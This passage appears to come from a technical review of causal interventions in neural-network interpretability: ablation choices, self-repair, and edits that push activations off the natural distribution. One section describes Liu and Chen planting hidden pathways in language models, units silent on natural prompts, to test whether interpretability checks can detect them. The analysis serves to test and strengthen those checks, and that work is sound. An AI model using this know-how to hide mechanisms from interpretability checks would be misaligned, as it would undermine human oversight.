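Resampling h1 from two different reference datasets gives the same result. Both edited datasets fill the activation space, so the density ratio between them exists, even though neither has one with the natural data. If the replacements have mean 6 in one dataset and mean 8 in the other, with variance 5 in both, the log ratio is 0.4·h1 − 2.8. A classifier would therefore learn a readout of h1, not of z1 or z2.

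### Extending beyond the observed range

Even an edit that stays within the image of f can take the network into a region that natural inputs never reach. Natural data determine what happens there only for some mixing functions, such as polynomials, whose values in one small region fix their values everywhere.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear and lack this property. In the bounded variant of the running example, z2 is never more than 1 above z1, so a later unit that computes max(0, z2 − z1 − 1) outputs 0 on every natural input. After independent resampling of z2, the unit is active on one run in six. For example, it outputs 0.5 when z1 = 0.2 and z2 = 1.7. The natural data would be the same whether the next layer ignored this unit or multiplied its output by 1,000.

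Grant and colleagues construct a small circuit with a unit of this kind. The unit outputs 0 on all four natural activations, but adding a difference of means to one of them activates it.

Many language models use smooth alternatives to ReLU, some of which in principle extend uniquely beyond the observed range. But a unit can output nearly zero on all natural activations and a large value elsewhere, so a finite sample of natural data provides little information about its behavior on unnatural activations.

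Causal representation learning can work even when the mixing is piecewise linear. In their synthetic experiments, Buchholz and colleagues used nonlinear mixing functions built from leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, and their method still recovered the latent variables well. The interventions acted on Gaussian latent variables, which can take any combination of values, so the method could learn from data on both sides of each kink in the mixing function.

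Polynomial mixing doesn't solve the problem off the plane either. A later layer could include the term c·(h1 − h2 − h3), which is zero on every natural activation for any c, but equals −3c after mean ablation of h1 on the usual input. So even if the later layers were exactly polynomial, unlimited natural data would not determine how they respond to an edit of h1 alone.

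## How much do results depend on the replacement value?

Natural data don't determine how a network responds to an unnatural activation, so two plausible replacement values could give quite different results. Several experiments have tested this by comparing different kinds of ablation on the same network and task. The measured effect often changed several-fold, and sometimes the conclusion changed too.

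### Deletion and spoofing

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways an ablation can damage performance. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of wrong information. For instance, replacing the whole vector (9, 5, 4) in the running example with (5, 3, 2) makes later layers respond as if to a different input. Zeroing h1 gives (0, 5, 4), a combination of conflicting values that the later layers never learned to handle.

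All total ablations remove everything the component carried about the input, so zero, mean and resample ablation differ only in how much spoofing they add. To keep spoofing to a minimum, the paper proposes inserting the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x; a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the network's ordinary output, M(x; a) is its output with the component set to a, and L measures the distance between them. For language models, L is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of output probabilities are identical. There is no formula for a*, so the paper searches for it by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

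No total ablation can have a lower average loss than setting the component to the constant that minimizes average loss. Let g(a) be the average loss over all inputs when the component is set to a. If an ablation draws its replacement independently of the input, its average loss is the average of g over the draws, which can't be less than the minimum of g. This holds for the average loss, but not for the loss of an output averaged over the draws. If gradient descent stops short of the true minimum, the measured loss is only an upper bound on that minimum.

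Suppose again that the next step in the running example computes max(0, z2 − 3), and that the loss is the squared difference between the edited and original outputs. These calculations are the report's own.

| Edit of z2 | New output | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| zero ablation | 0 | 1.00 |
| mean ablation (z2 = 3) | 0 | 1.00 |
| resample ablation | varies, 0.56 on average | 1.36 |
| optimal ablation (z2 = 3.56) | 0.56 | 0.68 |

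The optimal constant makes the step output 0.56, its natural average, which is the best guess without knowing the input. In the paper's terms, deletion causes a loss of 0.68, and spoofing causes any further loss. Resampling causes exactly twice as much loss as optimal ablation, because the inserted output varies around 0.56 as much as the original does.

Optimal ablation still produces unnatural activations, because setting h1 to any constant moves almost every activation off the plane. The paper allows this because the components of a real network nearly determine one another, so almost any edit creates a combination that never otherwise occurs. It counts such an edit as spoofing only if later layers respond to the difference. It also acknowledges that some components may have no uninformative value, in which case even the lowest loss includes some spoofing.

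### Single components in GPT-2

The paper compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as the one about Mary, John and the apple. It ablated the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small one at a time. MLP blocks are the parts of a transformer that process each text position on its own. The last row of the table uses a paired prompt that differs only in the names.

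| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with paired replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.59 |
| mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.83 |
| resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.83 |
| optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.91 |
| paired prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, the choice of replacement value accounts for two thirds of the loss under mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the loss under zero ablation. The average losses differ even more, with the loss under optimal ablation only 9% of the loss under mean ablation. This suggests that the excess loss is concentrated in the components that seem most important under mean ablation.

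The choice of value also affects which components seem important, as the correlation of 0.59 for zero ablation shows. The paper treats paired replacement as the best earlier measure of deletion because it keeps most of the prompt the same. But it still inserts particular wrong names, so it is an imperfect standard.

### Circuits for two tasks

A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly performs a task. Researchers test one by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* ran this test on IOI and on the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 Small completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. It searched for a good circuit under each method except zero ablation, and compared the circuits it found with random ones of similar size. The table gives the average KL divergence.

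| Task and circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Paired prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI, best found | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.176 | 0.191 |
| IOI, random | 4.529 | 6.527 | 2.723 | 4.264 |
| greater-than, best found | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| greater-than, random | 1.010 | 2.109 | 0.900 | 1.785 |

The IOI circuits contain 400 to 500 of the model's 32,491 connections between components. On the greater-than task, paired replacement gives a lower loss than optimal ablation. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because a paired prompt still carries information about the original. The paper also trained the constants for only 200 batches for this comparison, instead of 10,000.

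The random circuits test whether well-chosen constants could make any circuit perform the task. Such constants do help, but the random circuits' loss on IOI is still 15 times that of the best circuit.

Researchers had already found circuits for both tasks by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size have 29% less loss than the manual circuit for IOI and 42% less for greater-than. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits have 70% to 85% less loss than the manual ones. The paper presents this as evidence for optimal ablation, on the grounds that careful manual work probably found the important components. This reasoning is plausible, but it assumes the manual circuits are nearly right, which is part of what circuit evaluation is supposed to test.

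The choice of value also affected a conclusion about factual recall. Causal tracing usually adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower". The paper used an optimal constant instead, in GPT-2 XL. With noise, restoring five MLP layers at the subject's last token recovered 19.3% of the lost probability, while restoring them at all the subject's tokens recovered 33.8%. With the constant, the figures were 11.1% and 35.2%. The earlier claim that the last subject token has a special role therefore looks weaker with the constant.

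### Faithfulness scores

Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers test it. They surveyed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of settings. They then retested three published circuits. For the IOI circuit, they measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names as a percentage of the full model's gap.

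Wang and colleagues, who found the IOI circuit, reported a score of 87% when they replaced whole components with their means at selected text positions. The score fell when Miller and colleagues instead used activations from paired prompts. It rose when they ablated individual connections rather than whole components, with a median well over 100% at the selected positions. Ablating at every position lowered it again. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it fails to match the model.

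Even with fixed settings, the average hid large differences between prompts, including outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers can arise when the full model's gap is close to zero, because the score is calculated by dividing by that gap.

Their test of a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays shows the difference between deletion and spoofing especially clearly. The model chooses between three sports, so guessing gives 33% accuracy. Mean-ablating the whole model gave roughly 33%. Replacing its activations with those from a prompt about an athlete in another sport gave 0%, because the replacement supplied the wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under this replacement. Miller and colleagues note that the circuit's discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls facts and hadn't claimed to find the full circuit.

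In the single-component results above, though, paired replacement had a lower average loss than mean ablation. The two papers measure different things and compute their means over different prompts, so neither method is harsher in general.

### When the conclusion survives a change of value

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses zero and mean ablation to shrink a model. Zero pruning deletes a component, while mean pruning replaces it with a fixed vector, its average output. The algorithm works backwards from the last layer and permanently prunes any component whose ablation raises the KL divergence by less than a threshold.

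Mean pruning can remove a component that matters only for its average output, but zero pruning has to keep it. Zero pruning should therefore need larger circuits at the same threshold. The higher average loss under zero ablation in GPT-2 Small also suggests this. But the circuits may not be larger in every case, because removing one component changes how much the remaining ones matter.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines whether a circuit belongs to one task or supports many. It covers six tasks, including arithmetic, logic and science questions, and five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, it ranks the parts of the model by estimated importance and keeps the top 10%. The task's circuit contains the parts kept for at least half of the examples.

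Consistency is the share of each example's list that the task's circuit covers. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The main experiments use zero ablation. EAP-IG and RelP are methods for estimating importance.

| Measure | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
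| consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while circuits made of neurons are specific but hardly consistent. Zero ablation could have caused the lack of specificity, since every task might rely on the average output of the same MLP blocks. But the paper reports that its conclusions still hold when the experiments are repeated with mean ablation, which counts against this explanation.

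The rerun doesn't test consistency, which is measured by comparing lists of components and involves no zero or mean ablation. The specificity result may be robust because it compares two circuits under the same edit. If changing the replacement value raises or lowers both drops by similar amounts, the gap between them stays about the same, but an absolute score would change.

The method for estimating importance made a large difference. At the level of whole components, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

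### Self-repair

Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the change in the output when a researcher replaces the layer's contribution and holds all other layers at their ordinary values. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the responses of later layers.

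The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, although one would expect it to be larger because an ablation can also disrupt the layers that follow. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the contribution of attention layer 20, while the contributions of other attention layers barely changed.

To measure the compensation, McGrath and colleagues resampled the layers of their 7-billion-parameter model one at a time, on 1,209 prompts about facts. For each ablation, they compared the total change in the later layers' direct effects with the direct effect of the ablated layer. The two were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where the relationship explained 92% of the variance. Compensation was strongest at middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score.

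The 70% combines two mechanisms. Some attention layers contribute more after an ablation. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the top-ranked word, also lower it less when an earlier layer has stopped raising it. McGrath and colleagues call the normal lowering "erasure". By layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from reduced erasure.

The two mechanisms can be indistinguishable in an ablation. Suppose the output in the running example is h1 plus the contribution of one later component, and a researcher zeroes h1 on the usual input. (McGrath and colleagues use a similar toy model, but this version is the report's own.)

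| | Backup: adds 0.7·(h2 + h3 − h1) | Erasure: adds −0.7·h1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary output | 9 + 0 = 9 | 9 − 6.3 = 2.7 |
| output after zeroing h1 | 0 + 6.3 = 6.3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| direct effect | −9 | −9 |
| compensation | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| total effect | −2.7 | −2.7 |

With a backup, the small total effect understates the role of h1, which supplies the entire output in the intact network but seems, under ablation, to supply less than a third of it. With erasure, the small total effect of 2.7 is accurate, because it is exactly what h1 contributes after the later component has done its usual work.

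The distinction also matters for deciding whether self-repair is natural behaviour or a product of the edit. The erasing component is active on every natural input, but the backup component contributes nothing until an edit breaks the relation between h1, h2 and h3, so it would not show up in natural data. In real networks, the reduced erasure looks like ordinary behaviour, because the same MLP blocks already lower the score before any ablation.

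The attention backups are harder to explain, because ablation never happens in the network's normal use. Wang and colleagues had seen similar backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it could still contribute in GPT-2. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component and so reward redundancy.

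Another possibility is that layer 18 sometimes fails to recall a fact on natural prompts too, and layer 20 then supplies it. If so, a resampled activation would put the network in a situation that also occurs without ablation, and layer 20's compensation would be part of the network's normal behavior. A researcher could test this by finding unedited prompts on which layer 18 contributes little and checking whether layer 20 contributes more than usual.

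Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of self-repair. In the backup example, the best constant for h1 is its mean of 6, which gives an average squared loss of 0.45, compared with 5 without the backup. Because the method minimises the loss after later layers have responded, it may even select constants that trigger a backup. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* acknowledges that its circuits could draw on mechanisms the network doesn't normally use for the task, but considers many such mechanisms unlikely because they would waste capacity.

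Self-repair also makes the order of ablations matter. An algorithm that works backwards from the last layer, like that of García-Carrasco and colleagues, would test the backup first and delete it, because removing it changes nothing. Removing h1 would then have its full effect of 9, so the algorithm would keep h1. If the algorithm tested h1 first with a threshold above 2.7, it would delete h1 and might have to keep the backup.

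### Which disagreements are errors?

In the threshold example, the next step is known exactly, yet four ablations of z2 give losses of 1.00, 1.00, 1.36 and 0.68. All four losses are correct, because the ablations are different interventions and a causal model generally predicts different effects for different interventions. Zero, mean and optimal ablation are hard interventions that set z2 to different constants, while resampling is a stochastic one.

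Each edit measures something different about a component. Zero ablation shows what happens if the component contributes nothing, not even its average. Mean ablation shows whether later layers could still work with only that average, and resampling shows what happens if they receive the component's value from an unrelated input. Optimal ablation shows how well the network could perform without the component's information, and paired replacement shows how much depends on the property that differs between the two prompts.

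The gaps between methods can therefore be informative. For IOI, the best circuit's loss under resampling is about nine times its loss under paired replacement, while for greater-than the ratio is less than three. The IOI prompts use many sentence templates, so resampling usually changes the whole sentence. The greater-than prompts share a single template, so resampling and paired replacement make more similar edits. The comparison is rough because the circuits differ between methods, but the pattern is what one would expect from the intervention types.

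Other disagreements are measurement error. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score kept rising as they computed the means from more prompts. If two researchers run the same mean ablation with different sample sizes and get different results, at least one of them has a poor estimate, because both are estimating the same quantity. The same applies to a resample ablation with too few draws, or an optimal constant that hasn't finished training.

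## When does an unnatural activation mislead?

Researchers usually run ablations to learn how a network works on ordinary inputs. An edit can mislead them even when it produces the output they expect, because the network may reach that output in a way it never does on those inputs.

The running example can show this with a next layer constructed for this report. The layer has two units. Unit A copies h2, unit B computes h1 − h2 − h3, and the output is their sum. On natural inputs B is always 0, so the output is z2. To test whether h1 carries z2 to the output, a researcher patches in the value of h1 from a source input with the same z1 and a lower z2.

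| Activation | h | Unit A | Unit B | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| original input | (9, 5, 4) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| source input | (7, 3, 4) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| original, with h1 from the source | (7, 5, 4) | 5 | −2 | 3 |

A ignores h1, and B is never active on natural inputs. The patched output still matches the source's output, which misleadingly seems to confirm that h1 carries z2.

A researcher can't detect this mistake from the outputs alone. A + B simplifies to h1 − h3, so a second network could copy h1 and h3 and then subtract h3 from h1. It would give the same output for every input and every edit, but h1 would be part of its natural mechanism. The researcher has to look at the intermediate units to tell the two networks apart.

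### How often edits leave the natural region

Grant and colleagues show that patching individual coordinates almost always produces some unnatural activations. In the earlier disc example, the patched point was outside the disc, at √2 times the radius from the centre.

The general proof patches one coordinate at a time. Suppose that patching never leaves the natural region, and choose any naturally occurring value for each coordinate. Start from a natural activation with the chosen first value, patch in the second value from a natural activation that has it, then the third, and so on. Every step stays in the region, so the region must contain every combination of naturally occurring values. If it is also convex, containing the straight line between any two of its points, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. For any other convex shape, patching between some pair of natural activations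 gives an unnatural result, though the theorem doesn't establish how often researchers would encounter such a pair.

To see what happens in practice, Grant and colleagues measured three common methods on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching is steering with a difference of means. They used 100 contexts and four token positions at each layer.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with its reconstruction. They compared 2,000 reconstructions with natural activations.
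- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a subspace that plays the part of a variable in a simple causal model. Swapping the coordinates in that subspace between two inputs should then change the output as the simple model predicts. They used 1,000 such swaps.

Grant and colleagues' main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance the activations in one set must move to turn it into another. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than a matching set of natural activations was. This is unsurprising for sparse autoencoders, whose reconstructions are never exact. Grant and colleagues stress that the distances don't by themselves invalidate any of the methods.

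### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a departure from the natural activations a divergence. A divergence is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, adding a vector v to an activation h doesn't change the output of a weight matrix W if Wv = 0, because W(h + v) = Wh. A divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of a variable. Replacing 5 with 1 may then create a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but it doesn't change the behaviour.

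Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. The patch of h1 above gives the wrong idea of the network's natural mechanism, but it is good evidence that someone can control the output by changing h1.

A pernicious divergence activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an edit. Their example is the small circuit mentioned earlier, which has three ReLU units and assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is positive, and otherwise to class B. The average class A activation minus the average class B activation is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows what happens when a researcher adds this difference to each class B activation. The last row is the report's own addition.

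| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first class B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second class B, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| average of class A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

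Both edits change the decision to class A, as the researcher hoped. The first edit does so entirely through unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs.

Grant and colleagues note that moving the edited activation to the nearest point between the two natural class A activations removes the change. They conclude that the edit worked only because it was unnatural. But that point is the class A average, which this circuit doesn't assign to class A either. The projected activation is therefore no more natural than the edited one, and the test can't show whether a natural edit would have worked.

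A hidden pathway can also have no effect in the researcher's tests but change the behaviour in other contexts. In an extended version of the circuit, the output also depends on a context value and can be a third class, C. After the first edit, the circuit chooses C when the context value exceeds 0.75, whereas with natural activations the threshold is at least 1.25. A researcher who tests the edit only at low context values would miss this difference. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing edits in varied contexts, although nobody can test every context.

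### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an illusion of this kind in 2023. As Grant and colleagues explain, it combines two directions. The first carries information about the variable, but later layers ignore it. The second is dormant, meaning that natural activations don't vary along it, but it can affect the output and gives the edit its effect. The patch of h1 in the running example is similar, because h1 varies with z2, A ignores h1, and B responds only because the edit broke the usual relation between the activations.

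Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024 in which, according to Liu and Chen, they disputed how common such cases are in practice. Constructed examples can't settle that question because they show only that the illusion is possible. To settle it, one would have to know which successful edits in a real network relied on a hidden pathway, which is normally unknown.

### Planting pathways in real models

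Liu and Chen avoid this problem by adding hidden pathways to trained language models and testing which methods can detect them. Their September 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed. They tested GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions in total.

There are two main tasks. In the gender task, the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the agreement task, it chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". Each edit changes the activation at one position and layer, and succeeds if the model switches to the answer for the source prompt.

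Each configuration with planted pathways has 24 added units. A unit becomes active only when some quantity in a later layer exceeds its maximum over all the benchmark prompts by a margin, so the additions don't change the model's answers on those prompts. Liu and Chen tried four ways of connecting the units to the output:

- silent: new units affect the output scores directly
- hijack: the units drive one existing neuron
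- distributed: they drive 64 existing neurons
- in-range: they drive 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural

Liu and Chen label an edit by switching the planted units off and checking the answer again. If a successful edit then fails, they label it as having produced the right answer for the wrong reason, because it depended on the planted units.

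### Why distance is a poor guide

One way to find edits that succeed through the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen score each such measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one. A perfect measure scores 1, and random ranking scores 0.5.

On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations (local PCA) both scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than chance for every model and every type of pathway. Neither scored above 0.62 on the agreement task. Successes that came through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural activations than genuine successes.

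Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking edit change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. If so, the result depends partly on how strong they made the pathways. They set most of them so that exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation would move the difference between the two answers' scores by about 3. With weaker pathways, an edit would have to be larger to change the answer, and distance might be better at distinguishing these edits from genuine successes.

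Distance is also more useful for finding edits in which a planted pathway supplied most of the decision. When Liu and Chen included failed edits in this search, local PCA scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the first three types of pathway. So a large distance can be a warning sign, but a small one doesn't show that a successful edit used the natural mechanism.

This is a problem for simple rules based on distance. *reward-lens* labels an edit harmless if it lies far from natural activations but has a small effect, and pernicious if it lies far away and has a large effect. Every successful edit has a substantial effect, so among successes the rule has little to go on except distance. It uses a Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much activations vary in each direction. Liu and Chen's version of that distance scored anywhere from 0.28 to 0.82 among successes. (They did not test the library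 itself.)

Grant and colleagues propose a better-motivated check. They take the part of an edit that lies off the local natural surface, add it to a range of natural activations, and call it harmful if the output changes. In a small synthetic network, the check scored 0.87 among successful edits. In the language models it was inconsistent, with scores from 0.23 to 0.87.

### Clamping the later layers

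Liu and Chen's own test covers the neurons downstream of the edit. For each one, it records the range of values in natural runs that give the same answer. It then repeats the edited run with each of these neurons clamped to its range, and measures how much of the model's preference for the new answer disappears. In the running example, B is always 0 on natural inputs. Clamping it to 0 after patching h1 changes the output from 3 back to 5, so the whole effect disappears.

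The test can miss an unnatural combination of values when each neuron is within its own range, as in the patched activation (7, 5, 4). Liu and Chen therefore also tried a version that first moves each later layer's activation to a surface fitted to similar natural activations. The table gives the AUROC of both versions among successful edits.

| Type of pathway | Model and task | Clamping | Projection, then clamping |
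| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| silent, hijack or distributed | all models, both tasks | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| in-range | GPT-2, gender | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| in-range | GPT-2, agreement | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| in-range | Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| in-range | Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| in-range | Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| in-range | Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.65 | 0.75 |
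| in-range | Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| in-range | Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because Liu and Chen define the correct label by switching the planted unit off, and clamping a silent unit to its natural value of 0 does nearly the same thing. They describe the first three types as sanity checks and treat the in-range pathways as the informative test, where neither version is reliable.

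The scores can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 out of 1,024 to 66 out of 853, and the AUROC of the clamping test fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore report averages over many configurations. Self-repair is another complication, since later layers may compensate for the clamping.

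### Methods that search for an edit

DAS is especially vulnerable to hidden pathways because it searches for whatever direction produces the desired answer. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task depended mostly on the planted units. On the agreement task, the share ranged from under 1% in some GPT-2 configurations to 76% in Qwen. They attribute GPT-2's low share to a strong natural signal for agreement.

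They also ran a version of DAS that could not use the main natural signal, by excluding the 32 directions in which activations varied most and the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model. On the gender task, this version still succeeded on 8% to 26% of examples with these three types of pathway, and most of those successes relied on the planted units.

A high success rate for a learned direction is weak evidence about how the model processes natural inputs. The search can find any direction that produces the right answer, and the easiest one to find may work through a mechanism that natural inputs never use.

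### How common is the problem without planted pathways?

Unmodified models have no correct labels, so Liu and Chen counted the successes in which clamping removed more than the model's typical preference for the right answer. For full patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS, these cases made up at most 0.8% of successes in every model and task, and there were none in Qwen.

The restricted version of DAS had more mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, when only the DAS direction and the most variable direction were excluded, it succeeded on an average of 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of the 2,232 successes met the criterion. Liu and Chen think the natural signal probably extends beyond a few main directions, and they cite Wu and colleagues' reply.

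In Qwen, however, 49 of 154 agreement successes met the criterion with one direction excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. These edits pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range and did not rely on neurons that are almost never active. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows whether the model used an unnatural mechanism. The rate of about 30% on the agreement task also isn't an estimate for ordinary studies, because the search deliberately avoided the strongest signal.

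These results give some support to the view that the illusion is rare in ordinary use, but only for pathways visible in single neurons. On the planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of visible cases and at most 2.6% of in-range cases. Even if 30% of all successes relied on in-range pathways, a test that caught 2.6% of those successes would flag only 0.8% of the total. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it could miss pathways through attention or at other positions.

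### Keeping edits close to natural activations

One remedy is to penalise unnatural activations while searching for an edit, as Grant and colleagues do with the counterfactual latent loss. If a swap should produce an activation with the values u and w for two variables, they average natural activations that have those values to get a target. The loss is half the squared distance between the edited activation and the target, minus half their cosine similarity.

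They added this loss to DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model. When the loss was given a small weight, it reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the success rate. On a synthetic ten-class classification task, they then tried a version that applies only to the subspaces DAS has identified. Trained on this version alone, DAS reached a distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 when trained on behaviour alone. The success rates were almost identical, at 99.9% and 99.7%.

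DAS also did better with the new loss when it was trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, a larger distance in training went with a lower success rate in testing (R² = 0.73). But the slope was only −0.34. At that slope, the reduction in distance from 0.032 to 0.007 would raise the success rate by less than one percentage point. The runs also mixed three training methods, so the correlation may partly reflect other differences between the methods.

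A more basic weakness of the loss is that an average of natural activations may not be natural. In the three-unit circuit, the target for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the circuit doesn't assign to class A. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces divergence in general, rather than targeting the pernicious kind, and that it doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

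Liu and Chen apply a penalty to later layers instead. In GPT-2, at least 98.5% of DAS successes on the gender task relied mostly on visible planted pathways without the penalty, and under 5% did with it. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. For restricted DAS, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but at least 92% of the remaining ones still relied on the planted pathways. The penalty seems to help when a natural route is available but the search tends to find an unnatural one. Liu and Chen have not tested it on the larger models.

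Steering can also follow the shape of the natural activations. If they lie on a circle, a straight line between two opposite points passes through the empty centre, while an arc stays on the circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers this way from the average activation for one value of a concept to the average for another. It fits a curved surface to activations in the 64 directions of greatest variation, follows the surface in 50 steps, and leaves the rest of the prompt's activation unchanged.

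This method keeps the 64 edited coordinates close to natural values, but the whole activation can still be unnatural because the other coordinates keep their old values. Grant and colleagues' theorem covers this kind of edit. The result is certain to be natural only if the edited and unedited coordinates can occur in every combination of their values. The straight-line steering used for comparison replaces the entire activation, so a difference between the two methods could come from the shape of the path or from how much of the activation each one changes.

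### Checking edits against natural variation

Researchers can also report how unusual their edits are. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, where their edits to Gemma 3 27B suggested that the model stores a confidence estimate at the line break after its answer and retrieves it when later asked to rate its confidence.

To check that their interventions weren't simply disrupting the model, they compared the changes made by steering, patching and mean ablation with the natural differences between 3,000 trials. They measured the cosine similarity between the edited and original activations, and the ratio of their lengths.

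| Measure | Edits | Middle 90% of natural pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cosine similarity | above 0.99 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| ratio of lengths | 0.91 to 1.10 | 0.90 to 1.11 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the edits stayed well within natural variation. The length ratios support this, but the cosine similarity threshold is too loose. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 are nearly twice as far apart as two with a cosine of 0.997, so an edit could pass at 0.99 and still change an activation more than most natural pairs differ from each other.

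Their control at the next token is more convincing. The same edits moved the activations there by a similar amount. At layer 25, replacing the answer's tokens with average values left a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the original activation at both positions. Restoring the original activation at the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none. If any change of that size disrupted the model's confidence rating, both positions should have shown an effect.

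The control doesn't rule out a hidden pathway that starts at the line break. The misleading patch of h1 at the start of this section would also pass the check, since the patched activation is closer to the original than the natural source activation is, by both cosine similarity and length ratio. The patched activation (7, 5, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.993 to the original (9, 5, 4) and a length ratio of 0.86, while the source activation (7, 3, 4) has a cosine similarity of 0.989 and a length ratio of 0.78.
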